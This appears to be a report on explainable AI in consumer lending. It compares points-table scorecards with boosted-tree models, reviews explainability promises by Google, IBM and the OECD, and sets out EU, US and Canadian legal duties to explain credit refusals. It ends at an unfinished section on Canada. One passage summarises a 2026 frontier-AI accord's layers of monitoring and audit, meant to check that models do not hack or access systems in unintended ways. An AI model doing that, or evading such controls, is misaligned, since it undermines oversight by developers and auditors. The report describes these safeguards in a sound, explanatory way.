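# Commitments to Explainable AI: What Developers Promise and What Explainability Costs

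## What makes an algorithm explainable?

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why an algorithmic system produced a given output. It becomes an issue whenever an organisation uses software to help make decisions about people. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, starts with the examples of a loan applicant whom a credit-scoring system has turned down and a patient for whom a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. Both want to know why they got that result, whether it was fair and what they could change.

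Many developers of AI systems have promised to answer such questions. How fully they can do so depends heavily on the kind of model they build. This is easiest to see in consumer lending, where, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), firms have used statistical scoring since the late 1950s.

### Training and testing

Take a lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a year and wants to estimate how likely each applicant is to fall seriously behind on payments. It starts from records of past loans, with a row for each borrower, a column for each fact known at the time of application and a final column for what happened afterwards. The name for data in rows and columns is tabular data, as opposed to images, sound or free text. Each input, such as income, is a feature. (Researchers who study language models also use "feature" for a pattern inside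 the network that stands for something, which is a different thing.)

Training a model means having a computer adjust the numbers inside it until its predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Training a credit scoring model requires data on many bad loans as well as good ones; the Federal Reserve cites a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 defaults. Credit records could supply hundreds of inputs, but a typical scoring model uses eight to fifteen, partly because many of the possible inputs overlap.

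A flexible enough model can more or less memorise the loans it was trained on, so a close fit to them is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and test the finished model on those. Accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two other shares, the proportion of flagged applicants who default and the proportion of defaulters whom the model flags, so it is high only when both are high.

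Suppose 700 of the lender's 10,000 applicants would default. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is 93 percent accurate but useless, and its F1 score is 0. A model that flags 1,000 people, 400 of them future defaulters, is only 91 percent accurate but has an F1 score of 0.47. No real lender could count all 700 defaulters, because, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) notes, lenders usually see how a loan turned out only if they granted it. A developer can turn scores like these into release criteria, which are test results that a system must reach before anyone uses it.

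The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. The lender here is both. A bank that relies on FICO scores, which the American company Fair Isaac designs, is only a deployer.

### One applicant, two models

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) illustrate their method by training a short points table on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Suppose a lender adopts this table and hears from a 55-year-old woman with a mortgage. She has nine open credit lines and loans, owes 60 percent of her card limits and has paid late once before.

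| Input | Rule | Her record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 points off from age 52 | 55 | −2 |
| Share of card limits in use | 1 point per 10 percent, up to 15 | 60 percent | +6 |
| Open credit lines and loans | 1 point for eight or more | 9 | +1 |
| Real-estate loans | 1 point off for one or more | 1 | −1 |
| Earlier late payment | 9 points for any | Yes | +9 |
| Total | | | 13 |

In this system, more points mean more risk. A total of 9 or less corresponds to a 2.8 percent chance of serious delinquency, and a total of 10 to 14 corresponds to a 14.0 percent chance. The lender accepts risks of up to 10 percent, so it turns her down.

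The applicant can read the reasons for the decision from the scorecard. The late payment adds nine points to her total, the card balances add six, and nothing else adds more than one. She can also work out by hand what would have changed the decision. If she had owed 20 percent of her limits instead of 60, her total would have been 9 and the lender would have approved the loan. The scorecards lenders use are longer but work the same way. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) prints one in which higher scores are better, and every applicant starts at 385 and gains or loses points from there.

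The lender could replace the table with several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is she over 50? has she paid late in the past year?) that ends in a prediction. A single tree is easy to follow. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled showing a large one to Colorado judges for a late-1970s project on delays in criminal trials. One branch showed that cases took longer in District N, and afterward Breiman heard one judge tell another that District N had been dragging its feet all along.

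A model that combines several hundred trees is harder to explain than a single tree. In a boosted model, a common choice in credit scoring, the training procedure adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. With 500 trees of four questions each, the woman's score depends on 2,000 answers. Hundreds of them may involve her card balance, each time alongside different answers. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) point out in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that the lender has no table of coefficients to hand to a regulator.

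Boosted trees are hard to explain partly because of their volume and partly because an input has no fixed effect. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that on a conventional scorecard, a borrower who uses 85 percent of the available credit gets the same value for it whether the credit file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent arrears. Boosted trees can treat those two borrowers differently, which is part of their appeal but also means that no fixed value, such as "card balances: six points", holds for everyone.

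Even the main reason for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the difference in score. When they compared the same applicant, under the same model, with passing borrowers who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. A points table only partly avoids this problem, because ranking the reasons still requires a comparison, although the points themselves stay the same.

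Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while a vote of 100 trees got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Researchers dispute how far this trade-off holds.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The points table is an interpretable model, meaning that it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it turns inputs into an output. Small decision trees are also interpretable, as are generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input, so a developer can plot each input's effect. The 500 trees form a black-box model, which is too large or complex for a person to follow even with full access to it. The accuracy gap between the two kinds is the best black-box model's score minus the best interpretable model's score on the same unseen data.

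A lender with a black-box model can still offer reasons by applying a separate method to the model after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs, often using Shapley values from game theory. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change, such as the 20 percent card balance above.

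The lender then has to worry about faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed. This is hardly a concern with the points table, because the sum that explains the score is the sum that produced it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation, made after the prediction, about how the model reached it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that such an explanation may not reflect the true basis of the prediction. An applicant who reads a plausible list of reasons cannot tell whether they are the real ones.

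Explanations also differ in scope. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the behaviour of the entire model. The points table supplies both. With the trees, the lender may have only one. For example, it might know that late payments are the most influential input across all 10,000 applications but be unable to tell this woman whether hers led to her rejection.

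### Transparency, and a muddle of terms

Transparency, in the sense of publishing documents or code, is separate from explainability. The lender could post all 500 trees on its website, and an applicant who downloaded them would learn little. The points table would still be interpretable to the few people with access if the lender kept it secret. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST as part of a framework now under revision, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as different characteristics of trustworthy AI.

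The phrase "black box" tends to conflate complexity with secrecy. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) reprints a definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are merely proprietary. Only the first sense applies here.

Zschech and colleagues set out definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable" from thirteen publications, and the definitions conflict. Miller equates the two words. Molnar treats explainability as the stronger notion, which requires interpretability plus some additional context. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain a black box, which makes it an alternative to interpretable modelling rather than a form of it.

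Zhong finds three camps in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. One holds that interpretability implies explainability, and another holds that explainability implies interpretability. The third uses the words interchangeably, as Arya and colleagues more or less admit to doing. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) tended to see explainability as the broader term, and in 10 of 15 interviews they tied interpretability to a model's inner workings.

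This confusion matters to anyone holding a company to its word. A company that promises to make its systems "explainable" could mean either models as simple as the points table or black boxes with explanations added afterward. From here on, "explainability" covers both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, and the narrower terms keep the meanings given above.

### Who wants to know

Several people may ask why the lender refused the woman with 13 points, and an answer that satisfies one can be useless to another.

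The engineers who built the model want to find its mistakes, and they are interested in her case mainly as one of a batch. They would take the held-out records of past borrowers who scored 10 to 14 and check whether about 14 percent fell behind.

A loan officer has to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer earlier applicants with similar records, so that the officer can judge whether the model has treated the current applicant sensibly.

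She wants to know the main reasons and what she can do about them. An explanation for her should mention the card balance but not her age, because she cannot change her age and it worked in her favour.

An auditor might well start with the age row. The Federal Reserve explains that US rules let lenders use age only in restricted ways and forbid them to use sex, race or marital status at all, so an auditor has to know how the model treats all applicants. Even good explanations of individual refusals can miss a pattern across groups. Kanziga and colleagues built a hybrid of a scorecard and an opaque boosted-tree correction on survey data from four East African countries, using bank-account ownership as a stand-in for a lending decision. The share of people whose predictions owed more than 30 percent to the correction was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than among urban people,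 and 32 points higher among those with primary schooling or less than among those with more.

IBM's *AI Explainability 360* (2021) explains one credit model in three ways to meet the different needs of data scientists, loan officers and bank customers. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

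Applicants are probably served worst when a developer uses one explanation format for everyone. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) works through a credit-scoring case and argues that the output of current explanation methods suits developers. It cites experiments in which people who saw such output were unsure how to interpret it.

An interpretable model reduces this work but doesn't remove it. The engineer, the officer and the auditor can each read the part they need of the same points table, whereas the lender whose model has 500 trees must produce a separate explanation for each person and check that it is faithful to the model. But even with the points table, somebody still has to write to the woman and put "revolving utilisation, rounded to one decimal place" into plain words, telling her that she owes too much on her cards.

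## What have AI developers promised?

A developer that promises to make AI explainable may be promising to use interpretable models, supply explanations, pay for research into how models work, or publish documents about them. It would matter a great deal which of these the lender with 500 trees had promised.

If the lender had promised to use interpretable models, it would have to give up the trees and go back to something like the points table. If it had promised to supply explanations, it could keep the trees as long as it gave the people it refused some account of why, which it could generate with a post-hoc method. If it had promised only research, it could hire two scientists and continue refusing people without giving reasons. If it had promised to publish documents, it could put up a web page about the trees' training data and error rates.

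Google and IBM have both promised explanations, but neither undertook to build only interpretable models. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, made a research promise: it set a goal for 2027 of reliably detecting most problems in its models through interpretability research. Google has also promised to publish documents. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it issues model cards, which give "essential information regarding model creation, function, and intended use". A model card describes a model as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the model produced a particular output.

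### Google's promise of 2018

Google published seven AI principles in June 2018. AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit* traces them to an employee backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to go through drone footage. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the fourth, "Be accountable to people", it promised to design AI systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal".

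Google promised only to design systems with opportunities for explanations, which leaves the explaining to whoever runs the system. The opportunities had to be "appropriate" and the explanations "relevant", but Google did not say who would judge either. If a bank built its credit model with Google's tools, the promise would cover the tools, and a refused applicant would still depend on the bank for her reasons.

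In 2019, Google's cloud division released a toolkit for explaining models. AI Business reported that Google's 2018 principles "supposedly" guided much of this work. The toolkit helps Google's customers explain their models but doesn't oblige them to explain anything to the people those models score.

Google came closest to promising interpretable models in a set of recommended practices. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018), Google urged developers to "design the model to be interpretable", to plan for interpretability in advance and to communicate explanations to the model's users. Because these were recommendations, a team that ignored them would not have broken a promise.

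### What replaced it

The 2018 wording on explanations was still in Google's *AI Principles* in May 2024. In February 2025 the company replaced all seven objectives with three principles, called "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". The new *AI Principles* do not contain the words "explanations" or "appeal". The closest passage commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Of the three opportunities in the 2018 wording, only feedback remains, and it gives information to the company, whereas an explanation would give information to the user.

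Google's *Responsible AI*, which announced the rewrite, gives several reasons for it. AI had spread to billions of people since 2018, bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published their own frameworks, and countries were competing for leadership in AI, a contest that Google thought democracies should win. None of these reasons concerns explanations, which the announcement does not mention. Reporters also focused on other changes. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, wrote about the pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Google had also dropped without drawing attention to it.

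Google may still provide explanations, though it stopped promising them in February 2025. It says it now bases its yearly progress report on NIST's risk framework, which covers explainability. But a framework for organising a report is a weak substitute for an explicit promise, and nothing in Google's principles now entitles someone to an explanation from one of its systems.

Google has not restored the sentence. Its live web page, *Our AI Principles*, had the same three principles in December 2025. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, part of a service that automatically archives companies' policy pages, had recorded no change to the text by its last capture on 21 October 2026. Google's description of the principles' role has changed slightly. In 2018 Google called them standards that would "actively govern" its work. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026)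 calls them "north star standards" that guide its work.

### IBM's harder line

IBM went further than Google. One of IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency reads "New technology must be transparent and explainable". In guidance for teams that build AI, IBM quotes its own policy that companies must be able to explain what went into an algorithm's recommendations, and adds: "If they can't, then their systems shouldn't be on the market." Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, urged other business leaders to adopt similar principles and said that IBM "lives by them", according to CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?*. The article also reported that Google had questioned the value of explainable AI, arguing that humans aren't very good at explaining their own decisions either.

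What IBM's rule requires depends on what counts as explaining "what went into" a recommendation. On a strict reading, the company must be able to follow how the inputs produced the output. The lender would then have to withdraw its 500-tree model, and most modern AI would have to come off the market too. On a loose reading, a list of the inputs is enough, so the lender could keep its model and say only "income, age, card balances, earlier late payments and some others." IBM probably meant something in between, such as a post-hoc explanation that identifies the inputs that counted most. It would then matter a great deal whether the explanation is faithful, but IBM's wording doesn't require it to be.

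In its guidance, IBM asks teams to keep a record of an AI's decision processes and to let others verify them. It also acknowledges that users will sometimes not see the full process, and gives financial investment algorithms as an example. IBM thus distinguishes whether a developer can explain an output from whether it will explain it to the person asking, which a promise of explainability can easily conflate.

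IBM also wanted governments to act, arguing in a 2020 statement that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". The statement, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, proposed duties that would vary according to whether a company provided an AI system, owned it or did both.

### Principles written for everyone

Company principles resemble one another partly because many draw on common sources. IBM said in the same statement that it supported the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted these principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a principle headed "Transparency and explainability", under which "AI actors", roughly anyone who builds or runs an AI system,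 "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure".

The OECD is more exact than Google was about what an explanation should contain. It asks for "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors, processes or logic behind a prediction or decision. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary, the principle is meant to let people affected by a system understand its output, and let people harmed by the system challenge that output. A letter telling a refused applicant only that she "did not meet our lending criteria" would not let her understand or challenge the decision.

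Yet the OECD's wording gives developers several ways to avoid providing this information. The information must be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", and developers need provide it only "where feasible and useful". Our lender could reply that explaining 500 trees isn't feasible. The wording doesn't rule out this excuse, even though the lender itself chose to use the trees.

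The OECD would not penalize the lender either. Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024) describes the recommendation as a non-binding instrument that expresses a political commitment by the countries adhering to it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* says countries often implement the principles by adapting existing laws or writing new ones. Any legal duty to explain therefore has to come from those laws, which the next section covers.

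PANELFIT, a European project that produced data-protection guidelines for technology research, goes further than both companies and the OECD by telling AI developers what kind of model to build. Its *Opting for the technical solution* says they should in general favour "more understandable algorithms over less understandable ones".

The guidelines then qualify this by field. In healthcare, accuracy may matter more than explainability. Explainability is much more important in policing, because the police have to justify what they do to people. In recruitment, the two matter about equally. PANELFIT took this ranking from SHERPA, an earlier European project on the ethics of AI. The ranking doesn't include lending, so a lender would have to guess where lending belongs.

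PANELFIT gives firm advice in one case. If an understandable algorithm and an opaque one can deliver the same service equally well, the organisation responsible should choose the understandable one. In this report's terms, the rule applies when the accuracy gap is zero, but PANELFIT doesn't say how small a gap may count as zero. If the lender's trees had an F1 score of 0.48 and its points table 0.47, a manager could call the difference a trade-off to justify the trees, or noise to justify the table. How often the rule would apply therefore depends on how large accuracy gaps are in practice.

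PANELFIT also partly undercuts its own advice. In a box on the meaning of interpretability, it concedes that the concept is unclear and that this makes it hard to recommend particular types of model. It quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who observed that deep neural networks have an advantage for some kinds of post-hoc interpretation because they learn rich representations that people can visualise or put into words. I think this concession goes too far for tabular data, where a five-row table is clearly easier to interpret than 500 trees, even if interpretability is hard to define.

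### The White House commitment of 2026

The most prominent recent promise by AI developers does not include explanations. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while other outlets call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so it would not apply to a credit model in any case.

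Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them as well
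- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

None of the four requires a company to explain an output to anyone. The passages quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) are about supervision, for example that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor might want to look inside a model to check this, but the companies did not promise that the auditor would be able to understand what was there. The public may not learn much either, because the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

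The accord is still a useful comparison because the companies have since made it more specific. The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December all six had agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even so, an outsider will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could have checked in the same way whether Google's explanations were "relevant".

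### Five questions to ask of a promise

Readers can compare developers' promises by asking which systems each promise covers, to whom the developer will explain them, what standard the explanation must meet, what evidence will show that it meets that standard, and what happens if the developer breaks the promise.

Each question rules out a way of keeping the promise in name only. A lender that doesn't specify which systems it will explain could explain the one behind its marketing emails but not its credit model. If it doesn't specify the audience, it could give charts to its engineers and nothing to applicants. Without a standard, it could give "your credit history" as the reason for every refusal. Without evidence, an applicant has to trust that the reasons in her letter are the ones that affected her score. And if breaking the promise has no consequence, the lender can drop it as soon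 as it becomes expensive.

Google's 2018 principle and IBM's rule come out differently:

| Question | Google, 2018 | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | AI systems that Google designs, with no list | Any company's algorithms that make recommendations |
| Explained to whom? | "People" | People in general, though users may not see the full process |
| To what standard? | "Relevant" | An account of what went into the recommendation |
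| Shown by what evidence? | None named | A record of decision processes, open to verification |
| What if broken? | Nothing named | The system "shouldn't be on the market" |

Google's principle is broad in scope but specifies little else. The company's yearly reports on responsible AI, published since 2019, could have supplied evidence of compliance, but the principle didn't commit it to measuring explanations in them. Google removed the sentence stating the principle in February 2025, and the principles gave no recourse to anyone who had relied on it. The company had reserved the freedom to do this from the start, declaring a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

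IBM does better on evidence and at least names a consequence, which is taking unexplainable systems off the market, but it doesn't say who would do this. Because the principle is voluntary, it would be up to IBM to withdraw its own systems.

### Does vague wording make a promise empty?

One view is that a promise this loose is not a promise. It is hard to say what would have broken Google's 2018 commitment. If Google had released a system that explained nothing, it could have replied that no opportunity for explanation was "appropriate" there. The unsettled meaning of "explainable" makes a breach even harder to identify. Critics of the White House accord make a related complaint about voluntary commitments in general. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing the harms of AI takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

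The other view is that one precise rule can't fit every product. Google's announcement of its principles gave examples of AI ranging from spam filters and a talking digital assistant to wildfire prediction and cancer diagnosis. A rule such as "name the two inputs that counted most" works well for a credit model, but for a spam filter it would show spammers what to leave out. The inputs for a medical scan are pixels, and naming two of them wouldn't help anyone. A rule written in 2018 would also have been out of date within a few years, which is presumably why the OECD ties its principle to the state of the art.

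This second argument is a good reason to have different rules for different products, which is roughly what IBM proposed to regulators, but a poor one for having no rules. A company can keep a general principle and still answer the five questions separately for each product, as Microsoft tries to do with its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements for its teams. A vague principle does harm when the company never answers those questions, or doesn't let outsiders see the answers.

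A commitment for a single product can be short. A lender could write: "We will write to every applicant our credit model refuses, naming the two inputs that added most to the risk score and one change that would have led to approval. Each year an outside auditor will recompute 200 refusals and publish how many letters gave wrong reasons. Anyone who received a wrong reason will get a new decision from a loan officer."

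An auditor could check those letters by hand if the lender used the points table. With the 500 trees, the lender would first have to decide whom to compare each applicant with, because Sudjianto and Burakov found that the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group. The lender would also have to include that choice in its promise, or the auditor couldn't tell a wrong reason from a right one.

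## Which explanations does the law demand?

Even a lender that has made no promises about explainability may have to explain its decision to the woman with 13 points. EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of an automated refusal, and US credit law to the lender's main reasons. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit models, and Canada's financial regulator has written a guideline on the models that banks and insurers use. Most of these duties fall on the deployer.

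| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation in charge of the automated processing | The person assessed | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer | Deployer | December 2027 for credit models |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | August 2026, with large gaps |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | The refused applicant | 1970s |
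| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Bank or insurer | Mainly its own reviewers and managers | May 2027 |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about her by automated means alone. Lawyers long debated whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month.

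The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

An Austrian court found this answer inadequate in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. A second court then asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could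 check the answer.

The CJEU required a simpler explanation. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", and that a company must describe in plain language the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed account of every step, which would be neither concise nor intelligible. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

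This is a counterfactual explanation, and our lender can give one with either model. With the points table, it adds up the woman's points again. With the 500 trees, it runs her record with card balances of 20 percent instead of 60 and checks whether the result is an approval. Nobody has to understand the trees to do this, and the answer is exact because it comes from the model itself.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible but false account. The CJEU held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, the company had to explain the difference. The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision rested on the information she received. The CJEU confirmed that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but it did not give her a way to test the explanation, so she would have to rely on a regulator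 or a court for that.

The duty in this case fell on the company that calculated the score, although the phone operator had turned CK away. This follows from a 2023 CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. A credit bureau can therefore owe explanations to people it has never dealt with, but this duty does not extend to a developer that only sells scoring software and handles nobody's data.

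### Can a company keep its model secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could tell CK nothing more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access if disclosure would compromise a business secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so the company can show them its formula without making it public. The Court also cited the GDPR's preamble, under which concern for trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

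The conflict is smaller than Dun & Bradstreet made it sound, because the explanation the Court had in mind does not include the algorithm. If our lender tells the woman that she would have got the loan with card balances of 20 percent, it reveals very little about its 500 trees. Giving her everything on the Austrian expert's list would reveal a good deal more.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act divides duties between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. *Article 13*, as published online by the European Commission, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. If our lender had bought its trees from a software company, that company would have to give the lender this information but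 would have no obligation to the woman.

A black-box model can probably satisfy Article 13. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that the drafters expected some systems to lack that ability. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the ways to comply. It is unclear what counts as "sufficiently transparent", because Article 13 sets no test for it.

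The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, so its main use will be in cases the GDPR does not cover because a human made the final decision with the help of a score.

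The wording allows an answer with little detail. Our lender could write that its model estimated the woman's risk at 14 percent, that its limit is 10 percent, and that a loan officer followed the model. This would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but she would learn nothing about her late payment or card balances.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues for a fuller reading of Article 86, under which deployers should disclose the specific data they used and how those data led to the outcome. It notes that the CJEU worked out what "meaningful" requires by asking what people need in order to challenge a decision, and that Article 86 uses the same word. The argument is sensible, but BEUC also asks for official guidelines to confirm it and warns that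 without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed Article 13 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules of their own, such as medical devices.

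The postponement covers only three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text it has applied since August 2026. But few people can rely on it yet. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A lender that introduced its trees in 2025 and does not change them could argue that Article 86 does not apply to it. It could add that the clause classifying credit models as high-risk is also postponed. For now, a European applicant has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

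### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less explanation than the CJEU does, but it is more definite about the form. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific "principal reason(s)" for turning her down. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

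The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For the woman with 13 points, "late payment" and "card balances" would be enough, and the lender does not have to tell her that a balance of 20 percent would have got her the loan.

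The commentary describes how a lender may choose the reasons. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who passed narrowly, or among all applicants, and name the factors on which she scored furthest below that average. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send her different reasons and both comply. Sudjianto and Burakov's finding that the main reason can change with the comparison group thus matters legally as well as technically. The lender with 500 trees has no points to compare, so it needs a feature attribution method to produce something similar.

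In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*. The bureau's position was that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this applied even when the lender itself could not identify the reasons. Creditors that use third-party models "are not absolved from compliance", according to JD Supra. In a second circular, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else.

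The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and a copy of the list from June 2026 showed no change. The two were among 67 documents in a mass withdrawal. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it should not enforce or rely on the documents while its review continued.

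The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender with an opaque model still has to give accurate, specific reasons, and a refused applicant can still sue. But the regulator has withdrawn, and no longer relies on, its official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving those reasons.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and decided on applications.

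In March 2021, after examining data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, the department reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could cite lawful factors, such as credit scores, debts and income, for its decisions about the people who had complained. Lenders may assess each spouse's credit history separately, though many of the complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances should receive the same terms. The department criticised Apple and Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which the companies had begun to fix.

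The department found that Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but the staff who answered customers could not. This suggests that the model was not a black box that nobody could explain, as is often claimed. An interpretable model would not have helped if nobody had passed its reasons on to those staff.

The most famous complaint about an unexplained credit algorithm concerned a kind of decision that US law often does not require lenders to explain. Under Regulation B, a lender generally must give reasons when it refuses credit in roughly the amount or on the terms requested. A customer who accepts a card with a low limit without having requested a particular limit has not been refused credit in that sense.

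Individual explanations also could not have settled whether the bank treated women as a group unfairly. The department needed hundreds of thousands of records to answer that question.

### Canada's guideline for banks and insurers

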